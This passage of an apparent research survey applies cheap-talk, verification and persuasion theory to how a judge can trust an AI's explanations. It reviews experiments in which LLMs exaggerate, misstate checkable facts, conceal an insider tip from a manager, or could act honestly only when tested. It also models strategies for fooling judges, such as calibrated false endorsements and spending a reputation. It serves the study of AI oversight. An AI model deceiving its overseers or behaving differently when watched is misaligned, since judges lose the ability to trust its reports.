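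Suppose an AI proposes a plan with two parts, and the quality of each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The judge wants to accept the plan if the two qualities add up to at least 1, but can check only one part. A judge who ignores what the AI says can pick either part and accept if its quality is at least 1/2, which leads to the wrong decision a quarter of the time. The judge does better by letting the AI choose the part and raising the threshold to 2/3, because the AI will choose its better part. This rule is wrong only a sixth of the time, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better.

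Sometimes the judge should instead pick what to check at random. Suppose a plan has three parts, each equally likely to be good or bad, and deserves acceptance if at least two are good. If the AI only has to show one good part, every plan with exactly one good part is accepted, and the judge is wrong three times in eight. Under the best rule, the AI names two parts it says are good, and the judge checks one of them at random. If only one part is good, the AI now has a 50% chance of failing the check, so the judge is wrong three times in sixteen, compared with at least four in sixteen under any rule without randomization.

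Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a lawyer who claims that two witnesses contradict each other, before a judge who has time to investigate only one. One witness's account can't show by itself whether the two disagree, but the judge can make the lawyer state what each witness said and then investigate one at random. If the witnesses agree, at least one of the lawyer's statements is false, and the judge has at least an even chance of finding it. The same procedure would work on an AI that says two studies conflict. The AI's statements would be cheap talk on their own, but here the AI must commit to details before it knows which ones the judge will check.

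No rule can prevent every mistake. Suppose the judge should accept an answer only if both of its parts are sound. There are then three cases to compare, in which both parts are sound, only the first is sound, or only the second is sound. Under any rule, the chances of a wrong decision in these three cases add up to at least 1. If checking the first part would convince the judge to accept a fully sound answer, an AI whose answer is sound only in the first part could send the same message and pass the same check. For problems with two parts, though, the best rule is never wrong more than a third of the time.

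The judge doesn't need to commit to the best rule in advance, because Glazer and Rubinstein show that the AI has a best response to the rule that gives the judge no reason to depart from it. The rule is therefore easier to sustain than the spot checks described earlier, which the judge was tempted to skip.

### When the AI suggests what to check

A judge who hasn't settled on a rule may check whatever the AI points to. Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, analyze this with a seller who always wants a sale and a buyer who can inspect one feature of the product. The seller's talk can influence the purchase because the seller can direct the buyer to the product's best features. Without the inspection, it could not, for the reason given in the section on cheap talk.

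Letting the AI choose which part of its answer the judge checks can help both of them. Suppose an answer has three parts, each independently sound with probability 1/2, and the judge's gain from accepting it is the number of sound parts minus 1.2. A judge who checks one part at random and accepts the answer if that part is sound will accept half of the answers and gain 0.40 on average. If the AI names its best part and the judge checks that one, the judge will accept seven in eight answers and gain 0.45 on average.

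If the judge must give up 1.5 to use the answer, checking the part the AI named gains the judge only 0.19, compared with 0.25 from checking a part at random. The judge would do better to check a part the AI didn't name, so the AI can no longer steer the check to a single part. It can still name its two best parts without saying which is better. If the judge checks one of these at random, the AI gets 69% of its answers accepted instead of 50%, and the judge gains 0.28.

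Ball and Gao describe a 2006 follow-up by Glazer and Rubinstein in which randomizing no longer helps the judge when the AI chooses what evidence to present. When the judge does the checking, a passed check is weaker evidence if the AI suggested it. "You can verify the figure on page 3" may be true and helpful, but an AI that wants acceptance would say this only if that figure was right.

### An experiment with auditable claims

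*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* tested partial checking with two AI agents running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. One played a trader who proposed trades, and the other played a risk manager who approved or rejected them. In each round, the simulation set the trader's true intent (either hedging to reduce risk or speculating), the true risk figures and the limits that both agents knew. About half of the rounds were borderline cases, in which the trade was an acceptable hedge within 8% of the limits.

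In one condition, the trader submitted only the trade. In the other, it also submitted a brief explanation and fixed-format claims about its intent, its compliance with the limits and its confidence. The manager audited these claims against the truth with a set probability. Each setting ran for 200 rounds, repeated five times.

With the claims, the manager approved at least 96% of borderline trades at every audit rate. Without them, it approved about 9% when it never audited and none when it always audited. At an audit rate of 30%, the two agents' combined payoff on borderline trades averaged 1.61 with the claims and 0.13 without. Across all settings with claims, at most about 1% of approved trades broke the limits.

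Most of the gap in approvals follows from a rule in the design. The manager had to reject borderline trades that came without auditable claims, except for a few that were comfortably within the limits. Every borderline trade was acceptable, so the rule guaranteed that a silent trader would lose many good trades, whatever the language models did.

The experiment also provides little evidence that audits kept the trader honest. When the manager never audited, approval was just as high, and the combined payoff was as high as at any other audit rate. Claims that nobody will audit are cheap talk, so a trader that cared only about approval would have declared every trade compliant.

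The results on the deterrence condition support the same conclusion. The experiment varied the trader's incentives while the manager audited 30% of trades. In the standard setting, V was 1 and L was 2, so the manager would need to catch a third of all lies to deter lying. In a high-temptation setting, V was 2 and L was 1, which raised the requirement to two-thirds. The audits could catch at most 30% of lies, so the trader should have gained by lying in both settings. Only the third setting, with V = 1 and L = 4, met the condition. Yet trades that broke the limits made up only 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.0% of approvals in the three settings.

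The most likely explanation is that the trader mostly told the truth without needing a deterrent. About a fifth of audits failed, but that rate doesn't measure dishonesty, because a truthful claim could also fail by showing that a trade broke the limits.

The paper also reports that auditing one random claim worked about as well as auditing all four, and attributes this to deterrence. But the trader never failed a single-claim audit, while it failed 26% of the full audits. If it had behaved the same way in both cases, and each failed full audit had involved at least one false or non-compliant claim, it should have failed at least 6% of the single-claim audits. Perhaps it failed many of the full audits because the auditor compared claims with one another, which isn't possible when checking only one. In that case, the trader faced little risk from a single-claim audit.

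The experiment shows that a fixed format for claims can help a cautious judge approve good proposals from a mostly honest AI. It can't show whether the format or the extra information helped, because no condition let the trader explain itself in ordinary prose alone. By design, its audits also always found the truth, which is rarely possible for the questions on which people most need an AI's help.

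### Whether companies gain from making answers checkable

Grossman's unraveling argument suggests that AI companies would compete to make their products' answers easy to check, because customers would assume the worst about a company that did not. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* argues instead that a company in a crowded market may win more use by making its AI sound trustworthy and agree with its users than by giving them output they can verify. This argument is conceptual, and the paper has no data on what companies do.

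For example, suppose a company earns 1 for every answer a customer accepts, and 60% of its answers are correct. If it spends 0.1 per answer to make them checkable, customers accept only the correct ones, and it earns 0.5 per answer. If it relies on a confident tone instead, customers who insist on checking reject everything, and the rest accept everything. The confident tone is more profitable if fewer than half of the customers insist on checking.

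This leaves out customers who discover errors later and switch to a competitor. According to the paper, some users will probably be slow to do so. Users who care most about getting a lot done tend to skip checks, so they find errors late and may tolerate them if the result is usable.

Customers who check can protect those who don't, as long as the AI can't tell which customers check. If a caught lie costs the company four times what a successful lie earns, lying stops being profitable once one customer in five checks reliably. But every customer would rather leave the checking to someone else. The paper describes careful use of AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all users checked, but each has a reason not to. It proposes that institutions change those incentives by requiring audits and records of where an answer came from.

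## Does training or a track record make unchecked explanations credible?

Even with audits, a judge has to take much of what an AI writes on trust. Unchecked statements give the judge no information when the AI wants every answer accepted, as shown in the section on cheap talk. But that proof assumes that the AI chooses its best message afresh for each answer, and that the judge can infer the AI's strategy only from its incentives.

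A language model differs from that sender in two ways. Its developer sets its reporting habits during training, and a released model keeps the same weights from one question to the next. Anyone can also ask it questions with known answers and count how often it admits that it is wrong. A judge who has done this may know how much to trust what the model reports without knowing anything about its incentives.

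### What an endorsement is worth

Suppose the AI in the running example endorses all of its correct answers and admits a share h of its wrong ones. In the first section's table, h is 1 − q, so the judge can follow the AI's endorsements once h reaches 0.25. At h = 0.5, an endorsement raises the judge's belief to 0.75, and the judge gains 0.2 on average. This holds even if the AI has no incentive to admit its errors, as long as it does admit them and the judge knows how often.

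A fairly small test can measure h. A hundred questions would produce about 40 wrong answers. If the true h were 0.5, the share admitted would fall between about 0.35 and 0.65 in 95% of such tests, so the judge could usually be confident that endorsements were worth following. Distinguishing an h of 0.3 from 0.25 would take about 800 questions, but the difference matters less because the judge gains only 0.04 when h is 0.3.

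An honest AI can have a low h, since it can admit only the errors it recognizes. An AI that recognizes one in five of its errors and admits all of those has an h of 0.2. The judge should still ignore this AI's endorsements, even though it is completely candid.

### Choosing the habits in advance

If the AI's developer knows that judges will measure h, it can choose h with that in mind. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) study a sender who commits to a reporting rule before learning the state and shows the rule to the receiver.

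Their main example is a prosecutor who wants convictions. Three in ten defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report its result in full. If the investigation always found the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge convicts all 60, even though she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

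In the running example, the same design has the AI endorse 75% of its wrong answers, the rate at which the judge breaks even in the first section's table. The judge then accepts 90 of every 100 answers. Commitment raises the AI's payoff from 0 to 0.9 per answer but leaves the judge's at 0.

An endorsement from this AI raises the judge's belief that an answer is right from 0.60 to 0.67, and an admission of error lowers it to 0. But the AI endorses just enough wrong answers to leave the judge no better off on average than without its help. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this pattern is typical. A receiver who takes the sender's least preferred action is certain that it is the right one, and otherwise the sender generally leaves the receiver indifferent between two actions. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the judge would accept every answer without help, and the AI would have no reason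 to admit any errors.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender can also commit to remaining partly ignorant. A developer could give its AI a self-check that misses three-quarters of the AI's errors, then train the AI to report everything the check finds. The AI would never say anything it had reason to doubt, but the judge would still gain nothing.

A judge's best protection may be other judges who are harder to convince. Suppose half of all judges need a belief of 0.9 before they accept an answer, because a wrong one would do them more harm, and the AI has to treat all judges alike. If it endorses 75% of its wrong answers, only the less demanding half follow its endorsements, so judges accept its answers 45% of the time. If it endorses only one in six of its wrong answers, all judges follow its endorsements and accept its answers 67% of the time. The AI therefore admits five in six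 of its errors, and the less demanding judges gain 0.47 out of a possible 0.6. This works as long as at least slightly more than a quarter of judges are demanding.

### Getting the same result with evidence

An AI that can't commit to a rule may be able to use evidence to reach the same outcome as one that can. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, study a sender who knows the state, can prove any true statement about it, and always wants the same thing from the receiver. They find that this sender can do as well as one with commitment if and only if some outcome that is best for the sender under commitment meets two conditions. The state must fully determine the receiver's action, and in every state the sender must do at least as well as it would by proving exactly what the state is.

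The running example and the prosecutor's case both fail the first condition. In the running example, the judge under commitment accepts three-quarters of the wrong answers and rejects the rest, although the state is the same for all of them. If every correct answer had a proof, the judge would instead gain the full 0.6.

The result changes when the state has many possible values. Suppose the state is again the answer's chance of being right, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the AI can prove any true statement about it. Whenever the chance is at least 1/3, the AI proves only that it is at least 1/3. The average over that range is 2/3, which is just enough for the judge to accept. The judge therefore accepts two-thirds of the time, the most the AI could achieve with commitment, and the judge's average gain is 0.

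Unraveling prevented this kind of vagueness in the earlier section on proof because the AI wanted the judge's estimate to be as high as possible. Here the AI only wants its answer accepted. An AI whose answer has a 90% chance of being right already gets that, so it gains nothing by distinguishing itself from an AI whose answer has a 40% chance.

The judge could apply Milgrom's extreme skepticism and treat "at least 1/3" as exactly 1/3. The AI would then have to prove a chance of at least 2/3 to win acceptance, and the judge would gain about 0.17 on average, as much as if the AI revealed the exact chance every time. Titova and Zhang note that full revelation is also an equilibrium. Being able to demand proof is therefore worth between 0 and 0.17 to this judge, depending on how skeptically the judge reads a vague statement.

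Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, reach a similar result for a sender who starts out ignorant. The sender designs tests, runs them in private and chooses which results to show the receiver. It can't fake a result, but the receiver doesn't know how many tests it was able to run. Despite this secrecy, the sender's best equilibrium can give it as much as full commitment would. For this to hold, the sender must always be able to run at least one test, and the receiver must have some response that the sender likes no better than the ones it is aiming for, which in the running example is rejection.

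Suppose the AI does not know whether its answer is correct and can run a test either once or twice, with equal probability. It designs a test that every correct answer passes and that each wrong answer has a 63% chance of passing on each run. If it gets a pass, it shows that to the judge. Averaged over the two cases, 75% of wrong answers produce at least one pass. If the judge thought the AI had run the test only once, it would put the chance that the answer is correct at 0.70. Because it allows for a hidden failure, it puts the chance at 2/3 and accepts. The AI has to show evidence that looks slightly stronger than the judge requires, but the judge again gains nothing.

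### What training on acceptance selects

So far we have assumed that a developer chooses h deliberately. In practice, training sets most of a model's habits, and training that rewards acceptance may not find the value of h that maximizes it.

If training rewards the AI whenever a judge accepts an answer, it makes false endorsements more common, because the reward doesn't account for the damage each one does to the credibility of the others. Once h falls below 0.25, trust collapses, as in the section on cheap talk. A developer who trained many versions, gave judges time to get used to each, and kept the version with the most acceptances would stop at h = 0.25. The first case is cheap talk and the second is Bayesian persuasion. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), both appear in research on groups of learning agents, usually without being named.

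Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, make the same distinction for Q-learning and conclude that a Q-learner can engage only in cheap talk. Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of each message's payoff in each state. The learner improves these estimates by occasionally trying an unusual message. The receiver can't tell these experiments from ordinary messages, so the learner never sees how the receiver would respond to a known change of policy. The learner also ignores how a change in one state affects its payoffs in others.

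Whether it then settles into one of the equilibria of cheap-talk theory seems to depend on the receiver. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, had two simple learners play Crawford and Sobel's game, one as sender and one as receiver. The state had six possible values, and they ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias. Play typically settled within a million rounds, and most pairs ended up in an equilibrium, though neither learner had any game theory built in.

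Messages carried less information as the bias rose. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners reached the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative, and above 0.3 the only equilibrium in this version of the game is babbling. At lower biases, exact reporting is an equilibrium because the six states are too far apart for small exaggerations, but the learners reached it only when the bias was close to zero. In one variation, where low states were more common, the receiver did worse than if it had ignored the sender. Condorelli and Furlan had no convincing explanation for this.

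Calvano and colleagues paired their learning sender with a more capable receiver, which always knew the sender's current habits and chose the best response to them. When the two sides wanted the same thing and the state had 21 possible values, the sender always learned to give the receiver at least 98% of the gain from full information. This happened even when the sender began by babbling, because any message that happened to become slightly more common in one state got a better response there, so the sender used it there even more.

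With a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, the sender never settled on a fixed way of using its messages. It used a single message for the highest states, but in each lower state it kept drifting toward the message for a slightly higher one. Eventually it stopped using the lowest state's message, except in occasional experiments. The receiver learned to treat that message as uninformative, which made it attractive to the sender in states near the middle, and the cycle began again. Both sides still did better than in the best equilibrium that Crawford and Sobel's theory allows.

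This is the most encouraging result for a judge who cannot check what an AI says. Calvano and colleagues calculated the payoffs from the sender's habits at the end of each run, so the result describes a learner whose training stopped at an arbitrary point and whose habits the judge knows exactly. A judge who knows the actual habits can learn more than one who infers them from the AI's incentives. A judge who is slow to notice changes, such as someone who judges a new model by experience with the previous version, would lose that advantage. Calvano and colleagues suspect that communication could then become less informative and perhaps collapse into babbling, though they have not tested this. Their learner is also only a table of numbers with 21 states and 21 messages, which is far simpler than a language model.

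### Building a reputation and spending it

A sender that expects to be heard again has another reason to be honest. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. A person becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, but can also benefit from exploiting that credibility. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarize this line of research as showing that senders typically build trust before exploiting it.

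Suppose an AI will answer ten questions for a judge. Each time the judge accepts an answer, the judge then learns whether it was right. The judge thinks the AI is equally likely to be one that always admits its errors or one that cares only about getting its answers accepted. If the judge catches the AI endorsing a wrong answer, the judge will never accept another answer from it.

On the tenth and last question, an AI that cares only about acceptance has no later acceptances to lose, so it endorses its answer even if it is wrong. If its answer to the eighth question is wrong, a false endorsement gains it 1 but ends its credibility. Admitting the error gains nothing now but preserves an expected 1.6 from the last two questions. The AI therefore admits its errors on the first eight questions. On the ninth, admitting an error and lying about it are worth the same.

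The judge benefits from this, gaining 0.6 per question on the first eight. But an honest AI and a selfish one would have produced the same record up to that point, so the judge still thinks the two equally likely. The judge can infer from the record that the AI had reason to be honest then, but not what it will do when that reason is gone. For a commercial model, the last question might come just before the developer replaces it. A question with unusually high stakes would also remove the reason to be honest, because the AI could gain more from one lie than it would lose by no longer being trusted.

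Like penalties, this incentive weakens when errors go undetected. If the judge discovers only one in ten of the errors it accepts, the AI would have to expect at least ten more acceptances for honesty to benefit it.

An AI may benefit more from a reputation for partial honesty than from one for complete honesty. Arieli and Stewart cite work showing that, under some conditions, a sender whose messages are cheap talk can come close to the Bayesian persuasion payoff if it has a reputation to maintain. In the running example, the AI would build a reputation for admitting a quarter of its errors, which is just enough to keep the judge accepting.

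Concern for reputation can also distort what an honest sender says. *Political Correctness* studies repeated cheap talk in which some statements damage the speaker's reputation. Endorsing an answer could damage an AI's reputation in the same way if dishonest AIs endorse more answers than honest ones do. An honest AI that wanted the judge to trust it later would then have a reason to disown a few correct answers.

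### Questions the judge cannot grade

A track record of this kind requires someone to find out which answers were right. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) studies receivers who see a sender's past messages but not the past states, and finds that this record does not reveal the sender's strategy. Suppose a judge knows only that an AI has endorsed 80% of its answers. An AI that endorses every correct answer and half of the wrong ones would have that record, and following its endorsements would gain the judge 0.2 on average. An AI that endorses 80% of its answers at random would have the same record, but following its endorsements would lose the judge 0.16 on average.

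Judges can avoid this problem by testing the AI on questions they can grade, but those are the questions on which they least need its help. The AI may be less accurate on the others, in which case judges need a higher h. If only 40% of its answers to harder questions are correct, an endorsement is worth following only when h is at least 0.67, compared with 0.25 when 60% are correct. The AI may also recognize fewer of its errors on harder questions, so h is likely to be lower there.

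Even if the AI's accuracy stays at 60% on questions nobody can grade, its candor may not carry over to them. Suppose a test puts h at 0.5, and the judge fears that the AI admits none of its errors on ungraded questions. The judge should follow the AI's endorsements on them only if the chance that the test result carries over is at least 50%. If the AI had admitted every error in the test, that chance would still have to be at least 25%.

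That fear is more reasonable if the AI can tell a test from real use. A model with fixed weights can still respond differently to different questions, so it may admit errors only when someone appears to be checking. In the worst case, an AI that recognizes half of all tests could admit every error in those and none elsewhere. Its measured h would be 0.5 even though its h in real use was 0. To be sure of an h of at least 0.25 in real use, the judge would need to measure an h of at least 0.63 in the test.

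A better procedure is to let the AI answer real questions, then pick some at random and pay a specialist to grade the answers. The AI can't tell which questions will be graded, because nobody has chosen them when it answers. A judge with 2,000 questions could have 100 of them graded and learn as much about h as from the hundred-question test described above. The choice has to be random because other samples may not be representative. For example, the mathematical results that OpenAI released with Lean versions are a poor guide to the rest, since the results that were easiest to formalize may also have been the most likely to be right.

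Random grading cannot cover questions that no specialist can grade, but the judge can look for a trend in h across the questions that specialists can grade. If h is 0.8 on the easy ones, 0.6 on moderately hard ones and 0.4 on the hardest, a reasonable guess for questions that specialists can't grade is 0.2 or lower, and the judge should ignore endorsements there. If h stays level as the questions get harder, the judge has some reason to expect it to stay level on questions slightly too hard for specialists to grade. That inference fails if the AI can tell which questions specialists can't grade and behaves differently on them.

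## How do language models behave in these communication games?

A judge who measures a model's habits directly doesn't need to know what the model wants, but those habits would be easier to predict if models responded to incentives in line with the theory. Researchers have started to test this by having language models play the sender, the judge or both. In most of these tests, the model's payoff is only described in its prompt. In a few, researchers trained the model to persuade the judge.

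### Eight models in Crawford and Sobel's game

*Truthful AI Advisors* had eight models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each prompt gave the model a state between 0 and 1, its bias b and its payoff rule, and asked for one short message without an explanation. The bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. One version of the prompt told the model to maximize its own payoff, another stressed accurate and honest communication, and a third did neither. Each model received the same 200 states at every level of bias and in every version of the prompt.

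The study first tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. It later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Including the follow-up tests, the study made 39,569 calls.

A statistical program called a decoder played the judge, reading each message and estimating the state. The study divided the range from 0 to 1 into 20 equal bins and scored the messages by how much the decoder's estimate reduced uncertainty about which bin contained the state. The score is 1 if the estimate always reveals the right bin and 0 if the sender babbles. In the most informative equilibrium, it would be 0.53 at a bias of 0.01 and 0.18 at a bias of 0.12, where the sender can reveal only which of two intervals contains the state. The models scored about 0.96 and 0.82 at those biases.

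Nearly all the messages were numbers, usually the true state plus the bias. For the first four models at a bias of 0.04, the best-fitting line was 0.035 plus 0.994 times the state, so a model that saw a state of 0.50 would typically report about 0.53. The fit was looser at a bias of 0.12, partly because a model that saw a state above 0.88 couldn't add 0.12 without going past 1.

Telling these four models to maximize their payoff instead of being honest changed the score by less than 0.04. But they didn't all understand the game. When asked what estimate each side would like best, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly 15 times out of 15, GPT-4o 13 times, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 10 times and Llama once. Llama may just have been repeating the number in its prompt.

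### Two measurement errors

A decoder based on sentence embeddings would have led to the opposite conclusion. Sentence embeddings represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers but barely register the value of a figure such as 0.0592. With this decoder, the first four models scored an average of 0.30 when they had a bias. The equilibrium average is 0.32, so they would have appeared to play almost exactly as game theory predicts.

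The test with no bias showed that the embedding decoder missed much of the information in the models' reports. The models had no reason to exaggerate and reported the state almost exactly, yet this decoder explained only 53% of the variation in the states. A decoder that read the reported numbers explained 99%.

The study also found a fault in the program that counted how many intervals a sender used. The program penalized each extra interval so heavily that it could never count more than two, even for a simulated sender that used seven intervals perfectly. A corrected version counted correctly.

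### A hint about the equilibrium

In a follow-up test, the prompt also gave the number of intervals in the most informative equilibrium, but not their boundaries. The first four models never stated a correct interval. The reasoning models did so at rates that varied with the bias, from 84% to 99% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 65% to 80% for GPT-5.5, 27% to 64% for Claude Sonnet 5, and 20% to 45% for Kimi-K3.

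These models could therefore often work out the boundaries once they knew how many intervals to look for. To test whether the hint only reminded them of an answer they already knew, the study also gave them a number that was too high by two, which no equilibrium can have. The models usually didn't correct it. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 stated an interval from the true equilibrium in at most 2% of their messages, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 9% to 35%.

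Playing the equilibrium did not help the reasoning models. At a bias of 0.01, following the correct hint increased their losses, because the sender's expected loss is 0.0034 in the seven-interval equilibrium, compared with 0.0001 if the judge learns the state exactly.

### Why the result does not show honesty

The models gained nothing from vagueness because the decoder learned from each model's own messages which states went with which numbers. If a model always added 0.12, the decoder learned to subtract 0.12.

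As in the equilibrium, the sender's average loss was therefore the judge's loss plus b², so the sender did best by revealing everything. In Crawford and Sobel's game, an AI could get this benefit only by committing to honest reporting. The models got it without a commitment because the decoder adjusted to each model's habits after the model had sent its messages. The models never faced a judge who had to guard against further exaggeration. They received no replies and could not learn how a receiver would respond.

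The messages were also false. The prompt didn't say how the receiver would interpret a number. If a model expected the receiver to believe it, the best number to send was the state plus the bias, because the receiver's estimate would then be exactly what the model wanted. A user who believed these reports would have been wrong by the full amount of the bias.

Such a user would still do better than the judge in the equilibrium, because steady exaggeration does less damage than vague messages, as an earlier section showed. The models exaggerated by a steady, predictable amount, and this is the useful finding for a judge. *Truthful AI Advisors* claims only that models reveal more than the equilibrium predicts in this simple task, not that they are honest in general.

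### Human senders exaggerate in a similar way

People also reveal more than the theory predicts. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's theory in the laboratory. Less information got through when the two sides' interests diverged, as predicted, but senders consistently revealed more than they would in the most informative equilibrium. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behavior among Taiwanese participants in games with three and five possible states.

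According to *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, 25 years of experiments have produced little or no evidence that people use partitions. Senders instead seem to report the hidden state plus some amount, much as the models did.

One explanation is that people think only a few steps ahead. In the theory, exact reporting is ruled out by a cycle in which the sender exaggerates, the receiver corrects for it, and the sender exaggerates more. A sender who stops after any step still reports a precise number. Hsieh and Wang sorted their participants into types by how many steps they seemed to take. The language models' reports fit a sender who stops after the first step and adds the bias once, although that doesn't show that the models reasoned this way.

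The comparison with people is weaker for receivers. In Cai and Wang's experiments, messages contained more information than the most informative equilibrium predicts, but average payoffs were very close to those in that equilibrium, so the human receivers apparently did not use all of the extra information. The decoder in *Truthful AI Advisors* used nearly all of the extra information in the messages it read, so its scores show what a reader with access to many past messages and the true states could learn. A person reading a single message might learn much less.

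### Five models with claims that the judge can partly check

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies MixTalk, a game closer to ordinary explanations, where a judge can check some statements and not others. The sender is a job applicant, a patient making an insurance claim or someone selling a used car, and knows 12 or 24 facts about the case, each scored from 0 to 4. The receiver can check half of these facts, such as a car's service record, but not the rest, such as how gently the owner drove it.

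The sender chooses which facts to make claims about and what values to claim, and adds a short persuasive statement. Each claim reduces the sender's payoff. The receiver can then make between two and eight checks, depending on the version, before estimating all the facts. Each check reduces the receiver's payoff, and some checks are unreliable. The sender gains from correct estimates on some facts and from high estimates on others. Both sides know all these rules.

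If a fully reliable check contradicts any claim, the sender loses everything it would have gained from persuasion, and the receiver gets full marks for accuracy. An honest sender in MixTalk can still earn a good deal, whereas an AI with a wrong answer in the deterrence condition from the section on checking earned nothing by admitting the error. Suppose honest claims would earn the sender 0.5 and an uncaught lie would raise that to 0.6. Lying then lowers the sender's expected payoff once the receiver catches more than one lie in six, because a caught lie loses 0.5 and an uncaught one gains only 0.1.

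Mahmud and colleagues had five models play both roles, with 90 games for each pairing. The table shows their results in the version with 12 facts. The receiver's payoff is roughly its accuracy minus what it spent on checks.

| Model | Payoff as sender | Accuracy as receiver | Spent on checks | Payoff as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
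| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill as a sender and skill as a receiver are "largely inverse". Kimi was among the best senders but a weak receiver, and Gemini was the reverse. Among the four reasoning models, overall ratings in the two roles have a correlation of about −0.9. But four models is a very small sample, and adding GPT-4.1-mini, which did badly in both roles, brings the correlation close to zero.

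The table also suggests that the receivers differed mainly in how much they spent on checks, which ranged from 0.28 to 1.03, while their accuracy ranged only from 0.83 to 0.86. GPT-4.1-mini came last because it checked too much, even though its estimates were about as accurate as the others'. The game with 24 facts shows the same pattern. A judge choosing a model to review another AI's claims shouldn't infer from this ranking that persuasive models are easily fooled.

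A further test supports this reading. Mahmud and colleagues recorded how often the best receiver in each game had checked each kind of claim, and added this information and a spending limit to Grok's prompt. In the game with 24 facts, Grok's spending on checks fell by 19% and its payoff rose by 6%.

### How the senders used their freedom

As senders, Kimi and Grok made claims about nearly everything in the game with 12 facts, and both misstated facts that the receiver could check. Kimi's approach worked less well with 24 facts, where receivers caught its false claims more often. Gemini left out about half of the facts, weighted by importance, and wrote unconvincing statements. GPT-4.1-mini also left out about half but told almost no lies of any kind.

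Honesty lowered a sender's payoff only slightly in this game. GPT-4.1-mini's average payoff of 0.47 was only 0.06 below that of the best sender, and higher than that of Gemini, which misstated checkable facts about as much as Kimi and Grok did. The gap is only a rough guide to how much lying helped, because GPT-4.1-mini differs from the other models in many ways besides honesty.

With 24 facts, no pairing of sender and receiver models was stable. In every pairing, at least one side would have done better if a different model had taken its place. So the best sender depends on the receiver, and testing a model against one receiver may not show how persuasive it would be with another.

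### What happens when the rules on evidence change

Mahmud and colleagues also ran the game under three sets of rules. In the cheap-talk version, the receiver couldn't check anything and the sender faced no penalty for any claim. In the disclosure version, the receiver saw the true value of any fact the sender chose to mention. The third version was the ordinary game, with its limited checks.

The sender misstated facts much more in the cheap-talk version than in the ordinary game. In the disclosure version, it largely stopped misstating facts and instead left out those that did not help its case. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with disclosure, less accurate in the ordinary game and least accurate with cheap talk. The receiver also became more suspicious as claims became harder to verify, and wrongly rejected more true ones.

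This is the order the theory predicts, but the comparison used only one pair of models, Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver. The cheap-talk version also changed two rules, so some of the extra false claims may have appeared because making a claim no longer reduced the sender's payoff.

Disclosure did not lead to unraveling, since the sender continued to leave facts out. This may be partly because making a claim reduces the sender's payoff, as in Verrecchia's model, so a sender may omit a good fact if mentioning it would gain too little. The receivers' response to silence may also contribute. In the ordinary game with 24 facts, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini estimated omitted facts at almost exactly the average they would have expected before reading any message. This gives the sender good reason to leave out anything below average.

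### What a payoff in a prompt can show

In both studies, the sender's incentive was a few lines of text. A model that reads "your payoff is −(a − s − b)²" doesn't gain or lose anything whatever the receiver estimates, and its weights don't change with the score. It is following an instruction to act as if it had a bias, and how well it does so depends on how it learned to follow instructions and play roles.

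Such tests can still show what a model is able to do. The reasoning models' use of the hint shows that they can work out equilibrium intervals, and the senders in MixTalk show that models can lie selectively when prompted to maximize a payoff. The tests also show how a model behaves when a company writes a goal into the model's prompt, as a seller might for a sales assistant.

These results are much less informative about an incentive a model acquired in training. The AI in the running example gains from acceptance because developers rewarded it for answers that people approved of, and no prompt would mention this. It might not recognize the bias or be able to describe it. *Truthful AI Advisors* found no upward bias when b was 0, but this isn't good evidence that its models have no trained wish for approval. The prompt gave them a number to pass on, and reporting a high number didn't make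 them look better. A model explaining its own answer to a difficult question may have more reason to overstate its case, and it may not know whether the answer is correct.

A prompt can also make a model look less honest than it is. A model may treat a lie in a game like a bluff in poker but refuse to tell a similar lie to a real user. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), language models managing a shared resource lied to one another without being told to, but they lied more when the prompt explicitly allowed it. Requiring disclosure changed the kinds of lies they told but not how often they lied overall.

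Researchers can learn more about a model's own tendencies by holding the stated payoff constant. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a scenario in which a model trades shares after an illegal tip and must then report to a manager whether it had inside information. Concealing the tip brought no financial gain. Even so, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in a Gemma model, and 13 points higher in a Qwen model, when the manager didn't already know about the tip and could therefore be misled. The size of the effect depended on how the prompt framed the situation, and a follow-up on the exact wording was inconclusive.

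### Training a model to persuade

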